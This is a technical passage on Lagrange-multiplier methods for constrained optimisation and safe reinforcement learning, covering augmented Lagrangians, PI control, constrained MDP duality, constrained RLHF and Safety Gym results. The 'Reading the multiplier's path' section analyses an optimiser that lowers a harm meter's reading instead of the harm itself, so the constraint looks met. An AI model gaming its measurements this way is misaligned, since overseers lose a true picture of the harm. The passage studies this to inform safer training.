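The roots have no real part, so the pair circles the saddle point for ever, completing a cycle every 2π/√k units of time. A faster multiplier only shortens the cycle. By the distance argument, the pair never settles because a straight line has no curvature to bring it inwards. Starting from x = 1.5 and λ = 1 with k = 1, x swings between 0.5 and 1.5. Its average is 1, so the average iterate meets the limit although the system is over it half the time. Designers can use this average only if they can average or randomise policies.

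Arrow and Hurwicz wrote that the "naive" method oscillates when the Lagrangian is linear in both variables. They stopped the oscillation by raising the constraint function to a power greater than one, which makes it nonlinear.

Simultaneous discrete steps turn the circle into an outward spiral. With k = 1 and step size h, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps until the multiplier reaches its floor at zero. Updating the multiplier first, then using its new value to update x, stops the outward growth, but the cycling continues.

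Uzawa's variant fails in a different way, because −x + λ(x − 1) has no minimum unless λ is 1. For linear problems, Uzawa adds a quadratic term to the objective and proves that, if the term is small enough, the solution is still optimal for the original problem.

### Adding a penalty: the augmented Lagrangian

Another remedy puts the curvature into the constraint term. Add (r/2)(x − 1)² to the Lagrangian of the linear example, where r is the weight of the penalty. The characteristic equation becomes

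s² + rs + k = 0.

Any positive r makes the oscillations die out, and when r² ≥ 4k there are none. The saddle point does not move, because the added term and its slope are both zero at x = 1. A Lagrangian with a quadratic penalty of this kind is called an *augmented Lagrangian*. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Arrow and Solow. Hestenes and Powell turned it into a formal method in the 1960s, and Rockafellar extended it to inequality constraints.

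For an inequality constraint, the penalty is one-sided. It acts when the constraint is violated or close to its limit, and has no effect once the slack exceeds the multiplier divided by the penalty weight.

The penalty also makes Uzawa's variant converge in the linear example for any multiplier step size ρ between 0 and 2r, because each full solution followed by a multiplier step scales the multiplier's error by 1 − ρ/r. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, states a theorem with the same range for convex problems with linear equality constraints. For the continuous motion, *The proximal augmented Lagrangian method for nonsmooth composite optimization* (2016) proves that a related augmented function makes the pair converge to the set of saddle points when the smooth part of the objective is convex, even if it is not strongly convex.

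A larger penalty weight is not always better. With k = 1 and r = 100, the roots are about −0.01 and −100. The multiplier's remaining gap shrinks by only about 1% per unit of time, while x becomes unstable if its steps are longer than about 0.02. Numerical analysts call such a problem *ill-conditioned*.

The quadratic penalty is not enough on its own either. Without the multiplier, the linear example settles at x = 1 + 1/r, which is over the limit for every finite r. In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr compare a set of quadratic penalties to a machine built from rubber bands, which never holds together perfectly.

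A fixed penalty can hold the limit exactly if it has a kink there. Suppose we add the penalty w × max(0, x − 1) to the earlier loss (x − 3)². Just above the limit, the loss falls at a rate of 4 per unit of x, so x stops at 1 for any w above 4, the value of the ideal multiplier. This is called an *exact penalty*. It works even in the earlier problem of minimising cos x under a limit on sin x, where no fixed weight on sin x itself succeeds. With the limit at 0.5, any w above about 1.73 puts the minimum at the limit, because the penalty is zero below the limit and so gives no reward for slack. But designers have to choose a weight above a threshold they do not know, and gradient steps jump back and forth across the kink. Errors in the meter also move the kink, so with the meter that reads 0.5 too low, x stops at 1.5.

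### Reacting to the trend

Several methods leave the Lagrangian alone and change how the variables move. *Proportional-integral control*, or PI control, makes the multiplier the sum of a term for accumulated violation and a term for the current violation. As an update rule, it is

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × violation + ω × (violation − previous violation)),

where ω sets the strength of the proportional term. When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and acts as a brake, so the multiplier does not climb so far past its ideal value. In the linear example the characteristic equation is s² + ωs + k = 0, the same as for a quadratic penalty of weight ω.

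Researchers who study games call this rule *optimistic* ascent because it extrapolates the latest change in the violation. Stooke and colleagues, who introduced the proportional term for learned multipliers, also tried a derivative term that responds to how fast the violation is changing. It gives earlier warning, but their analysis suggests it may be prone to instability.

The *extragradient* method takes a trial step, computes the slopes at the trial point, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those slopes. The *Bibliography* in the documentation of Cooper, a software library for constrained deep learning, cites Korpelevich's 1976 paper as the method's source and also lists a 1980 paper by Popov that modifies the Arrow–Hurwicz method. In the linear example with k = 1, the extragradient method multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 − h² + h⁴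 at each step. At h = 0.1, the distance halves about every 139 steps, whereas the plain method doubles it in the same number of steps. Each extragradient step requires a second computation of the slopes.

PI control needs neither this extra work nor a change to the optimiser. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the optimiser as a black box that receives a multiplier and returns new parameters. The controller measures the constraint at those parameters and uses the violation as its error signal. The method assumes that a higher multiplier makes the optimiser reduce the constrained quantity.

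### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are nearly the same method

The two characteristic equations match because PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method are equivalent for equality constraints. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the two methods then produce exactly the same sequence of parameters. In the augmented Lagrangian method, a multiplier λ pushes on the parameters with force λ × (slope of the constraint), and a quadratic penalty of weight c pushes with force c × violation × (slope of the constraint). Together they act like one multiplier of size λ + c × violation. PI control builds that sum into its multiplier, so it pushes on the parameters with the same force.

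This also removes a disadvantage that Stooke and colleagues saw in the penalty method, whose formula has a curvature term that their formula for PI control lacks. The PI multiplier already includes the proportional part, so both methods have the same curvature, written differently.

The exact match requires the coefficients c and ω to be equal and constant, the multipliers to start from suitably matched values, and the optimiser to take a single gradient-based step between multiplier updates. The optimiser can be Adam, which is popular for neural networks. The theorem does not cover several optimiser steps per multiplier update.

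Safety limits are usually inequalities, for which Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove less than they do for equalities. PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method then follow different paths, because the step that keeps multipliers from going below zero is applied once per round in the first and twice in the second. Both methods still converge to the same set of solutions from nearby starting points, provided that every constraint exactly at its limit has a positive multiplier. The paper proves convergence from any starting point only for convex losses with linear equality constraints and a unique solution.

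The result better justifies a widely used heuristic and helps with tuning it. A larger ω damps oscillation and lets training reach more solutions, until ill-conditioning sets in. A sufficiently negative ω can make a good solution unstable. But the right ω for a given problem depends on the curvature at a solution not yet found, so designers still have to tune it in practice.

### What goes wrong without convexity

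The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Platt and Barr studied this case in 1987, using an analogy with a moving mass. Combining the two equations, with the multiplier speed set to 1, gives

acceleration of x + A × velocity of x + violation × slope of the constraint = 0,

where A is the curvature of the loss plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. A plays the part of friction. The system has an energy, half the squared velocity plus half the squared violation, and positive A drains it. If A stays positive and the variables stay bounded, the motion dies out with the constraint satisfied. For several variables A is a matrix, and the condition is that it is positive in every direction.

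Without convexity, A can be negative at the solution training is meant to find. In the earlier example of cos x with sin x at most 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, with a multiplier of about 0.58, and A there is −1.15. Negative friction adds energy to the motion, so a run that starts beside the solution moves away from it. A quadratic penalty of weight r adds r times the squared slope of the constraint, which is 0.75r at this point, so the friction becomes positive once r exceeds about 1.54. Platt and Barr use a general theorem of this kind: above some threshold weight, the friction is positive in a region around the solution, and a run that begins in that region and stays there converges.

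The failure looks different with Uzawa's variant. As λ passes 1, the minimiser over x jumps from π/2, where sin x is 0.5 over the limit, to 0, where it is 0.5 under. With a small step size, λ climbs to about 1 and stays close to it, so a graph of λ appears to show convergence. But x keeps switching between π/2 and 0, and sin x never equals the limit.

In an experiment on decoding noisy signals, with a linear objective and a non-linear constraint, Platt and Barr found that the plain method oscillated without dying down. Adding a penalty of weight 0.2 stopped the oscillation for grids of 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 units, and weights from 0.02 to 2.0 all worked. They also applied the plain method to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities. For 120 cities, the tours satisfied the constraints and were about 6% longer than those from simulated annealing, a slower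 and more thorough search. Both problems are small by present standards, but the decoding experiment shows that the penalty weight does not always need careful tuning.

Deng and colleagues describe results in which the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value even without convexity, as long as the penalty weight is also treated as a dual variable. Using these results requires finding the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, which gradient training of a network is not guaranteed to do. The remaining guarantees are local. They cover runs that start close enough to a solution, but that solution may be a poor one.

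### Limits that nothing can meet

All of this assumes that some setting of the parameters satisfies the constraint. Suppose the harm in the first example is x + 2, x cannot go below zero, and the limit is still 1. The smallest possible violation is then 1, at x = 0. With Uzawa's variant and a step size of 1, the multiplier goes from 0 to 4 and then to 6, at which point x reaches 0. The multiplier then rises by 1 at every step without end, while x stays at 0 and the violation stays at 1.

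Platt and Barr describe the same effect with two contradictory constraints, x = 0 and x = 1. Their method compromises between the two, and the multipliers diverge to plus and minus infinity. They suggest capping the multipliers at some large value. This keeps them finite, but a multiplier at its cap is only a fixed penalty, and the violation remains.

This kind of growth has an after-effect that control engineers call *windup*. Suppose the multiplier has reached 106 when the unavoidable 2 units of harm disappear, so that harm is now just x. The system could move to x = 1 at once, but it stays at x = 0 for another 100 steps while the multiplier falls by 1 per step. During that period, the multiplier is very high even though harm is well below the limit.

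### Reading the multiplier's path

The plain rule adds up measured violations, so the multiplier's value mostly reflects past violations. In the oscillating run with k = 5, the multiplier peaked just as the violation ended, and at its next low point, about 3.7, x was on its way back over the limit. To detect a current problem, designers do better to watch the measured violation directly.

Cycling can come from a multiplier that moves too fast, an objective with too little curvature, or a non-convex problem in which the optimiser jumps between distant solutions. These causes look alike on a graph, but slowing the multiplier or adding a penalty helps to tell them apart. In the linear example, slower updates only lengthen the cycle, while a penalty ends it.

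Smooth convergence is no evidence that the meter is accurate, because a faulty meter can leave the motion undisturbed. With the meter that reads 0.5 too low, the first example settles in the wrong place, but the characteristic equation is still s² + 2s + k = 0. Near the saddle point, the pair therefore converges at the same rate and oscillates at the same frequency as with an accurate meter. A meter that shows half of the real harm changes the last term to k/4, so the multiplier behaves as though it were four times slower. For k between 1 and 4, this removes an oscillation that an accurate meter would produce.

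A multiplier that grows without end is a stronger signal, because it shows that the reading has been above the limit on average. Either no setting of the parameters satisfies the constraint, or the optimiser cannot find one. Training on the measured quantity alone can help check whether the proxy is the cause. If the reading still stays above the limit, the proxy is not the cause.

But the multiplier can also stop growing because the optimiser has distorted the reading instead of reducing the harm. In the earlier case, where harm is x + 2 and the limit is 1, suppose that the optimiser can lower the reading by an amount m without changing the harm, and that doing so adds 10m² to the proxy loss. The best m for a given multiplier is λ/20, so at λ = 6 the distortion is only 0.3. The reading still exceeds the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and the distortion grows with it. At λ = 20 the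 distortion reaches 1, the reading meets the limit and the multiplier levels off, although the real harm is still 2.

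## Duality in constrained Markov decision processes

The convergence proofs for primal-dual dynamics rely on convexity, which neural networks lack. Reinforcement learning problems have a structure that partly avoids this difficulty. Although a policy's expected reward and cost are complicated functions of its action probabilities, they are linear functions of how often it takes each action in each state. Written in terms of those frequencies, the constrained problem is a linear programme, so there is a multiplier for which the Lagrangian's maximum equals the constrained optimum, though knowing that multiplier may not be enough to find the optimal policy.

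### From policies to visit frequencies

A constrained Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the starting state and for each move between states. Every state–action pair has a reward and one or more costs. The policy has to maximise expected reward within the cost limits. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives weight γ^t to the reward and costs at step t.

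The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the set of visit frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used as coordinates:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t).

These frequencies add up to 1. Expected discounted reward is the sum of ν(s, a) × reward(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, and expected discounted cost has the same form.

The frequencies have to balance. For every state s′,

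total frequency of s′ = (1 − γ) × P(start in s′) + γ × sum over s and a of ν(s, a) × P(s′ given s and a).

Any non-negative numbers ν(s, a) that satisfy these equations are the frequencies produced by some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. The equations, the cost limits and the objective are all linear in ν, so the problem is a linear programme.

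A small example shows why the change of variables matters. Suppose a system earns 1 if it continues in two states in a row, and the episode ends if it stops. A policy that always continues earns 1, and one that always stops earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that continues half the time in each state, which earns 0.25 on average. Averaging their visit frequencies instead gives a policy that continues half the time in the first state and always in the second, because only the continuing policy reaches the second state. Its average return is 0.5, halfway between the returns of the original policies.

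Without constraints, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, but this can fail when constraints are added. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example. Only the first step counts, and it is scored on reward and on a second measure whose average must be at least 0. A system that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which scores 1 on reward and −1 on the second measure. A system that starts on the right scores 1 on both. If the system always starts on the left, it must always stay. If it starts there 75% of the time, the best policy there is to stay with probability 2/3. If it starts there half the time or less, it can always move right.

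So harmless starts offset harmful ones, and compliance depends on the mix of starts. A policy trained with 75% left starts would average −1/3 on the second measure if all deployment starts were on the left.

### The duality gap is zero

For any multiplier, the *dual function* is the highest Lagrangian value any policy can reach. It is never below the best permitted reward, because a policy within the limit has no excess cost to subtract. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimises this upper bound. The difference between the lowest bound and the best permitted reward is the *duality gap*.

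*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (*Slater's condition*). The proof takes the best policies for two different constraint limits and forms a weighted average of their visit frequencies. This mixture satisfies the same weighted average of the limits and earns the same weighted average of the rewards. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem gives a zero gap.

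The result covers the set of all policies. A neural network can represent only some of them, and the gap may then reopen. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy to within ε, where ε is the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. With one constraint, solving the dual problem then loses at most

(reward bound + λ × cost bound) × ε/(1 − γ),

where λ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds and λ equal to 1, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2, when total discounted reward can reach 100.

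That gap is small, but real networks may not meet the conditions for it. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every distribution over actions. The convergence theorem in the same paper also assumes that ordinary reinforcement learning comes close to the best policy for every multiplier. In a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap effectively vanished when an exact path-finding algorithm supplied the best policy. It shrank more slowly with single policy-gradient steps and grew when the policy had to treat neighbouring squares alike.

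### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and average cost may not exceed 0.5. If p is the probability of A, the best permitted policy has p = 0.5 and earns 0.5. The Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ.

The best response is to always choose A when λ < 1 and always choose B when λ > 1. The dual function is therefore 1 − 0.5λ for λ ≤ 1 and 0.5λ for λ ≥ 1, with a minimum of 0.5 at λ = 1. The duality gap is zero, as the theorem requires. But the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is 0.5 for every p, so the correct multiplier gives no information about which policy to use.

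If we train with a step size of 0.3 and find the best policy after each update, the multiplier climbs from 0 in steps of 0.15 until it reaches 1.05. The policy then switches to B, the multiplier drops to 0.9, the policy switches back to A, and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost tends to the permitted 0.5, because the violations add up to the multiplier divided by the step size, and the multiplier never exceeds 1.05. Depending on when training stops, the final policy is either A, which has twice the permitted cost, or B, which complies but earns nothing.

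In the theorem that Paternain and colleagues prove, convergence of the dual problem refers to the value of the dual function. Here that value alternates between 0.55 and 0.525, close to the correct answer of 0.5, but the policy at each of those moments is as far from p = 0.5 as possible.

Ties of this kind are common. For any fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal for it. But constrained problems often have only randomised solutions, and in those cases several policies must tie at the correct multiplier. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can respond.

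A fixed penalty cannot avoid the problem either. Whatever rewards the designers give A and B, the best policy is always to choose A or always to choose B, unless every policy is equally good. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward function that stays the same over time cannot express a wider class of problems, which includes constrained ones. Designers could insist on a deterministic policy, perhaps because a randomised one is hard to justify to the people it affects. In the example, that leaves only B and a reward of 0. In larger problems, even checking whether a permitted deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

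Szepesvári argues that papers on constrained reinforcement learning usually make the mistake of updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which lets the policy reach an extreme before the multiplier responds. He simulated a mirror image of the two-action problem with step sizes that shrank at different rates, and only the slower variable settled. Slowing the policy therefore made it converge, but slowly and with oscillations that he found worrying. He had not seen a complete analysis of this approach.

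### Averaging policies, or keeping the multiplier running

If the average of the policies over training satisfies the constraint, designers could deploy that average by storing every policy and drawing one at random each time. But storing thousands of large networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters instead does not average their behaviour. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also note the safety risk that a policy drawn at random may violate the constraint badly even if the mixture satisfies it.

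*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving the policy the multiplier as an additional input. During training, the policy learns the best response to many different multipliers. In deployment, the multiplier starts at zero and keeps changing with the measured shortfall, and the policy responds to its current value.

Their main example is a monitoring task with a home state and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at home. The optimal policy chooses at random between the two available moves in every state. Yet when both multipliers are 1, every policy scores the same, and at other values the best responses include staying in one region for ever. With state augmentation, the agent switches between such policies and meets both requirements on average.

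The accompanying theorem guarantees that the long-run average of each constrained quantity meets its requirement with probability one. Average reward comes within η × b²/2 of the best possible, where η is the multiplier's step size and b bounds the gap between any single reading and the limit. In the two-action example with a step size of 0.3, that bound is 0.0375. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded readings, and unbiased estimates of each policy's averages. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their requirements. The plain primal-dual method can also comply on average if it keeps training in deployment, but it reacts late. In the small monitoring task, about 8,000 rounds passed between the multiplier crossing 1 and the policy switching, because the policy had to relearn its response each time.

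State augmentation solves the mathematical problem, but only for costs that may be spread over time. In the two-action example, it would still choose A half the time and incur the full cost each time. It also needs a way to measure cost that works in deployment, because the multiplier now influences the deployed system's actions.

### A KL penalty breaks the tie

The KL penalty used in language-model training can remove the difficulty. Suppose the reference policy in the two-action example chooses A and B equally often, with β again as the weight of the penalty. The best response to a multiplier λ is now

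p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/β)).

At λ = 1 this gives p = 0.5, so the correct multiplier produces the correct policy. With β = 0.1, the policy chooses A 73% of the time at λ = 0.9 and 38% of the time at λ = 1.05, instead of switching from always choosing A to never choosing it. With the same step size of 0.3, the multiplier comes within about 0.01 of its final value after eight updates.

A larger step size needs a larger penalty. Near the solution, each update multiplies the multiplier's error by 1 − (step size)/(4β), so training converges only if the step size is below 8β. At β = 0.03 that limit is 0.24, and a step size of 0.3 makes the policy oscillate again.

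The reference policy also affects the multiplier. If it chooses A 90% of the time, the multiplier must rise to 1 + β ln 9, or about 1.22 at β = 0.1, to bring p down to 0.5. If it chooses A 10% of the time, a multiplier of about 0.78 is enough. The reward, the cost and the final policy are the same in both cases, so the multipliers differ only because training started from different policies.

### Guarantees for the final policy

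Even with a KL penalty, training can fail to settle if the policy takes only small steps between multiplier updates. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this by applying optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier. They prove that the distance to the saddle point falls by at least a constant factor per round, assuming Slater's condition, bounded reward models, and a reference policy that gives every response some minimum probability. This result applies to policies that can take any form. For neural networks, they prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on how accurately each update is computed.

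Their demonstration has two actions, a limit of 0.3 on the probability of the rewarded one, and a reference policy that already sits at that limit. The optimistic method converges and the plain method does not, but this depends on the settings. If both variables update at once and the policy takes natural-gradient steps (steps scaled by their effect on its probabilities), a linear approximation near the solution shows that the plain method converges when the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24. The demonstration used 0.6. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, Li and colleagues likewise chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that it tolerates poor tuning, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned plain method. The scores also came from the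 same learned models used in training, so they could not reveal an error in the cost model.

The augmented Lagrangian also breaks the tie, without any reference policy. With a quadratic penalty of weight 4 added to the two-action example, the best response becomes p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/4, which is 0.5 at λ = 1. Under the update rule that Lu and colleagues use, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.75, and p falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and then 0.5625.

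The penalty squares the average cost, so the effective reward for each action depends on how far the current policy is from compliance. This is a difficulty because standard methods assume a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy still comes within ε of the best reward and of the cost limit after a number of gradient evaluations at most proportional to 1/ε⁶. A tenfold gain in accuracy could take up to a million times as much computation. The proof requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. It covers small problems and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in sufficiently expressive features, but not neural networks.

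In a small grid world with a cliff, the augmented method converged smoothly, while a plain primal-dual method oscillated. Two earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees did about as well as the augmented method. With linear features, a standard Lagrangian version of PPO also did about as well, although it has no such guarantee. The usual method can therefore work without one, but Lu and colleagues warn that the plain approach is sensitive to its settings.

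### Learning the constraint from a fixed set of comparisons

All these results take the reward and cost as given. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) accounts for the error from learning them. Two sources of judgements, or *oracles*, compare pairs of responses. One supplies the objective, and the other supplies a score whose average must stay above a minimum. The learner has only a fixed set of comparisons.

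Because the objective includes a KL penalty, each multiplier has a unique best policy, and the problem reduces to finding one number. After T updates of the multiplier, the true violation is at most

ε₂ + L × R/(T + 1),

where ε₂ bounds the error in the learned constraint score, R is the largest multiplier the algorithm allows, and L measures how quickly the average score responds to the multiplier. More training shrinks only the second term, and better preference data is needed to shrink ε₂.

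The paper also proposes a cautious version that tightens the limit by ε₂. If the error bound holds, the policy satisfies the true constraint as well as the measured one. The bound requires true scores to be linear in known features, people to choose between responses according to a particular statistical model, and the comparisons to cover the relevant differences between responses. Even then, the guarantee is for an average over prompts from a known distribution, not for each response.

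The experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Safety was the objective, and the constraint set a minimum for helpfulness. The policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt. The estimated violation fell from 0.2394 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data, and was zero on the test data. The learned safety score also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60.

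Latham and Moharrami set the limit at 70% of the estimated helpfulness gain available from choosing the better response each time, which is why the starting figure is 0.2394. The fall to 0.0006 shows that adjusting the multiplier produced the policy that meets this limit on the learned score. They state that these scores do not measure true welfare. The experiment also used a step-size rule and an averaged multiplier that the theorems do not cover.

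The theoretical error bound is too large here to show whether a violation of 0.24 is gone. The fitted parameters had a norm of about 116, and at that size the main formula for ε₂ gives only its default cap of twice the norm, about 232.

Comparisons are also a weak source of limits because no number of them can reveal a constant offset, as in the faulty-meter example. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged but moves the average relative to an absolute limit. Latham and Moharrami note that such offsets do not affect a limit set relative to the reference policy, such as "at least 0.2 better than before".

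### What the guarantees assume about the cost

In every guarantee here except the error bound for learned scores, the supplied cost defines the constraint, so the theorems hold even when that cost is inaccurate. The table gives the solution to the two-action problem, without a KL penalty, for several measured values of action A's cost, whose true value is 1.

| Reading for A | Multiplier | Probability of A | Measured violation | True violation |
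|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1 | none (slack of 0.01) | 0.5 |

As the reading falls from 1 to 0.51, the multiplier nearly doubles, but only because each unit of measured cost now brings more reward. The increase can be mistaken for a firmer response to harm. At 0.49 the constraint stops binding and the multiplier drops to zero, although the policy has hardly changed.

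Last-iterate methods ensure that the final policy meets the limit on measured cost, but not necessarily on true cost. With the cost reading of 0.8, plain training alternates between always choosing A and always choosing B, while a method that converges settles on choosing A 62.5% of the time. The resulting policy's measured cost is exactly at the limit, but its true cost is 25% above the limit.

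## Simulated control experiments in which the cost is measured exactly

The true violations in the last table all came from measuring the cost incorrectly. This cannot happen in a simulator, because the program that reports the cost also defines it. The measured violation therefore equals the true violation, apart from noise from averaging over a limited number of episodes. Any remaining violation comes from the multiplier rule, the optimiser or how the designers framed the limit.

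### Safety Gym and its successor

Much of this work uses OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of environments and tools for testing whether systems respect safety limits while they learn. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes 18 benchmark environments, plus nine for debugging task performance separately from safety. A simulated robot earns reward for a task and incurs cost for unsafe behaviour, and the designers set a limit on the average cost. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

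Ray and colleagues also object that designers cannot know the right fixed penalty weight in advance. They add that even a weight that produces a safe final policy may allow a great deal of harm during training.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends three scores: the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. The third score includes harm done during learning, but it can hide swings in cost. If the limit is 25, a robot whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same average as one that stays at 25, but it exceeds the limit half the time. Some later studies therefore also report how often the cost exceeds the limit and by how much.

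Ray and colleagues also answer the criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem, since somebody still has to write the cost function. They reply that cost functions can be learned from human data, just as reward functions can. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling one product. Safety Gym cannot test either point, because the simulator supplies the costs.

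*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiaming Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks of four types. In Goal, the robot travels to a target while avoiding obstacles. In Button, it presses buttons while avoiding hazards. In Circle, it moves around a circle as fast as it can without leaving a bounded region. In Velocity, it moves fast without breaking a speed limit. The robots range from a simple point to bodies with many joints to coordinate.

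### Early results

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms for training policies, TRPO and PPO, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO that works out a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. They were surprised that CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. One plausible explanation is that if each CPO update slightly underestimates the penalty needed, the violation persists, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps growing until the violation ends.

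A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found the same ranking. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while CPO and related methods kept more of the reward but were less safe, particularly with complex robots. On tasks with a robot arm, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward. A low cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward, since a robot that does very little may also be safe.

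### Making the multiplier react faster

Stooke and colleagues tested the plain multiplier update in a Safety Gym task in which a legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. The full PID rule, which adds proportional and derivative terms, damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. They reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

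They also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ to stop a large multiplier from causing very large policy steps. At λ = 4, for instance, the reward has a weight of 0.2 and the cost a weight of 0.8. With one constraint, this changes the size of each step but not the balance between reward and cost.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, explain why an oscillating multiplier can destabilise a policy. Their policy weights each action by exp((expected reward − λ × expected cost)/β), much as a policy trained with a KL penalty does, so a modest change in λ can make a common action rare. For example, if two actions differ by 1 in expected cost and β is 0.1, raising λ by 0.5 divides the odds of the higher-cost action by e⁵, about 148.

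To address this, they use the augmented Lagrangian, and they report competitive reward and fewer violations than earlier methods. They also claim that the added penalty leaves the action probabilities unchanged at the ideal multiplier. But by their formula, the penalty is zero only for actions whose expected cost is exactly at the limit, and it makes all other actions less likely relative to those.

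*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-controlled and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian methods converged on its Reacher task. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues state that PID control often does not outperform the plain update, citing *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by Spoor and colleagues.

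One comparison in *Saute RL* also shows that a method can have a lower average cost but worse extreme episodes. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the average cost was 16.7 with a plain multiplier and 13.7 with PID. But the worst 1% of episodes had a cost of at least 64 with the plain multiplier and at least 83 with PID. Both multipliers respond to the average cost, so neither directly prevents a few very bad episodes. *Saute RL* proposes a method that aims to keep almost every episode within its budget. That method had an average cost of 0.2, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost.

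### Disturbance rejection

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Mingxu Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from control engineering called active disturbance rejection. It treats the multiplier as a force that acts on the cost, and everything else that changes the cost, including noise and the policy's own learning, as a single unknown disturbance. A running calculation, called the observer, estimates the disturbance from recent costs and multipliers so that the next multiplier can cancel it.

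The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. The resulting multiplier has the same proportional, integral and derivative terms as PID control, but they act on the gap between the cost and the moving target. It also has a term for the target's acceleration.

The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost broke the limit, for four training algorithms on two tasks with simulated cars.

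| Training algorithm | CarPush: plain | PID | Disturbance rejection | RacecarGoal: plain | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

Disturbance rejection had the fewest violations in all eight comparisons, and PID did better than the plain update in seven. The improvements for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal were small compared with the variation between runs. Even the best combination broke the limit in 29% of training, although every cost from the simulator was correct.

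Mingxu Zhang and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time to see which mattered, using PPO on RacecarGoal. The full method broke the limit in 33% of training, against 79% for PID. It broke the limit in 65% of training without the moving target and 54% without the observer's adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore came from the moving target, which eases the limit in gradually.

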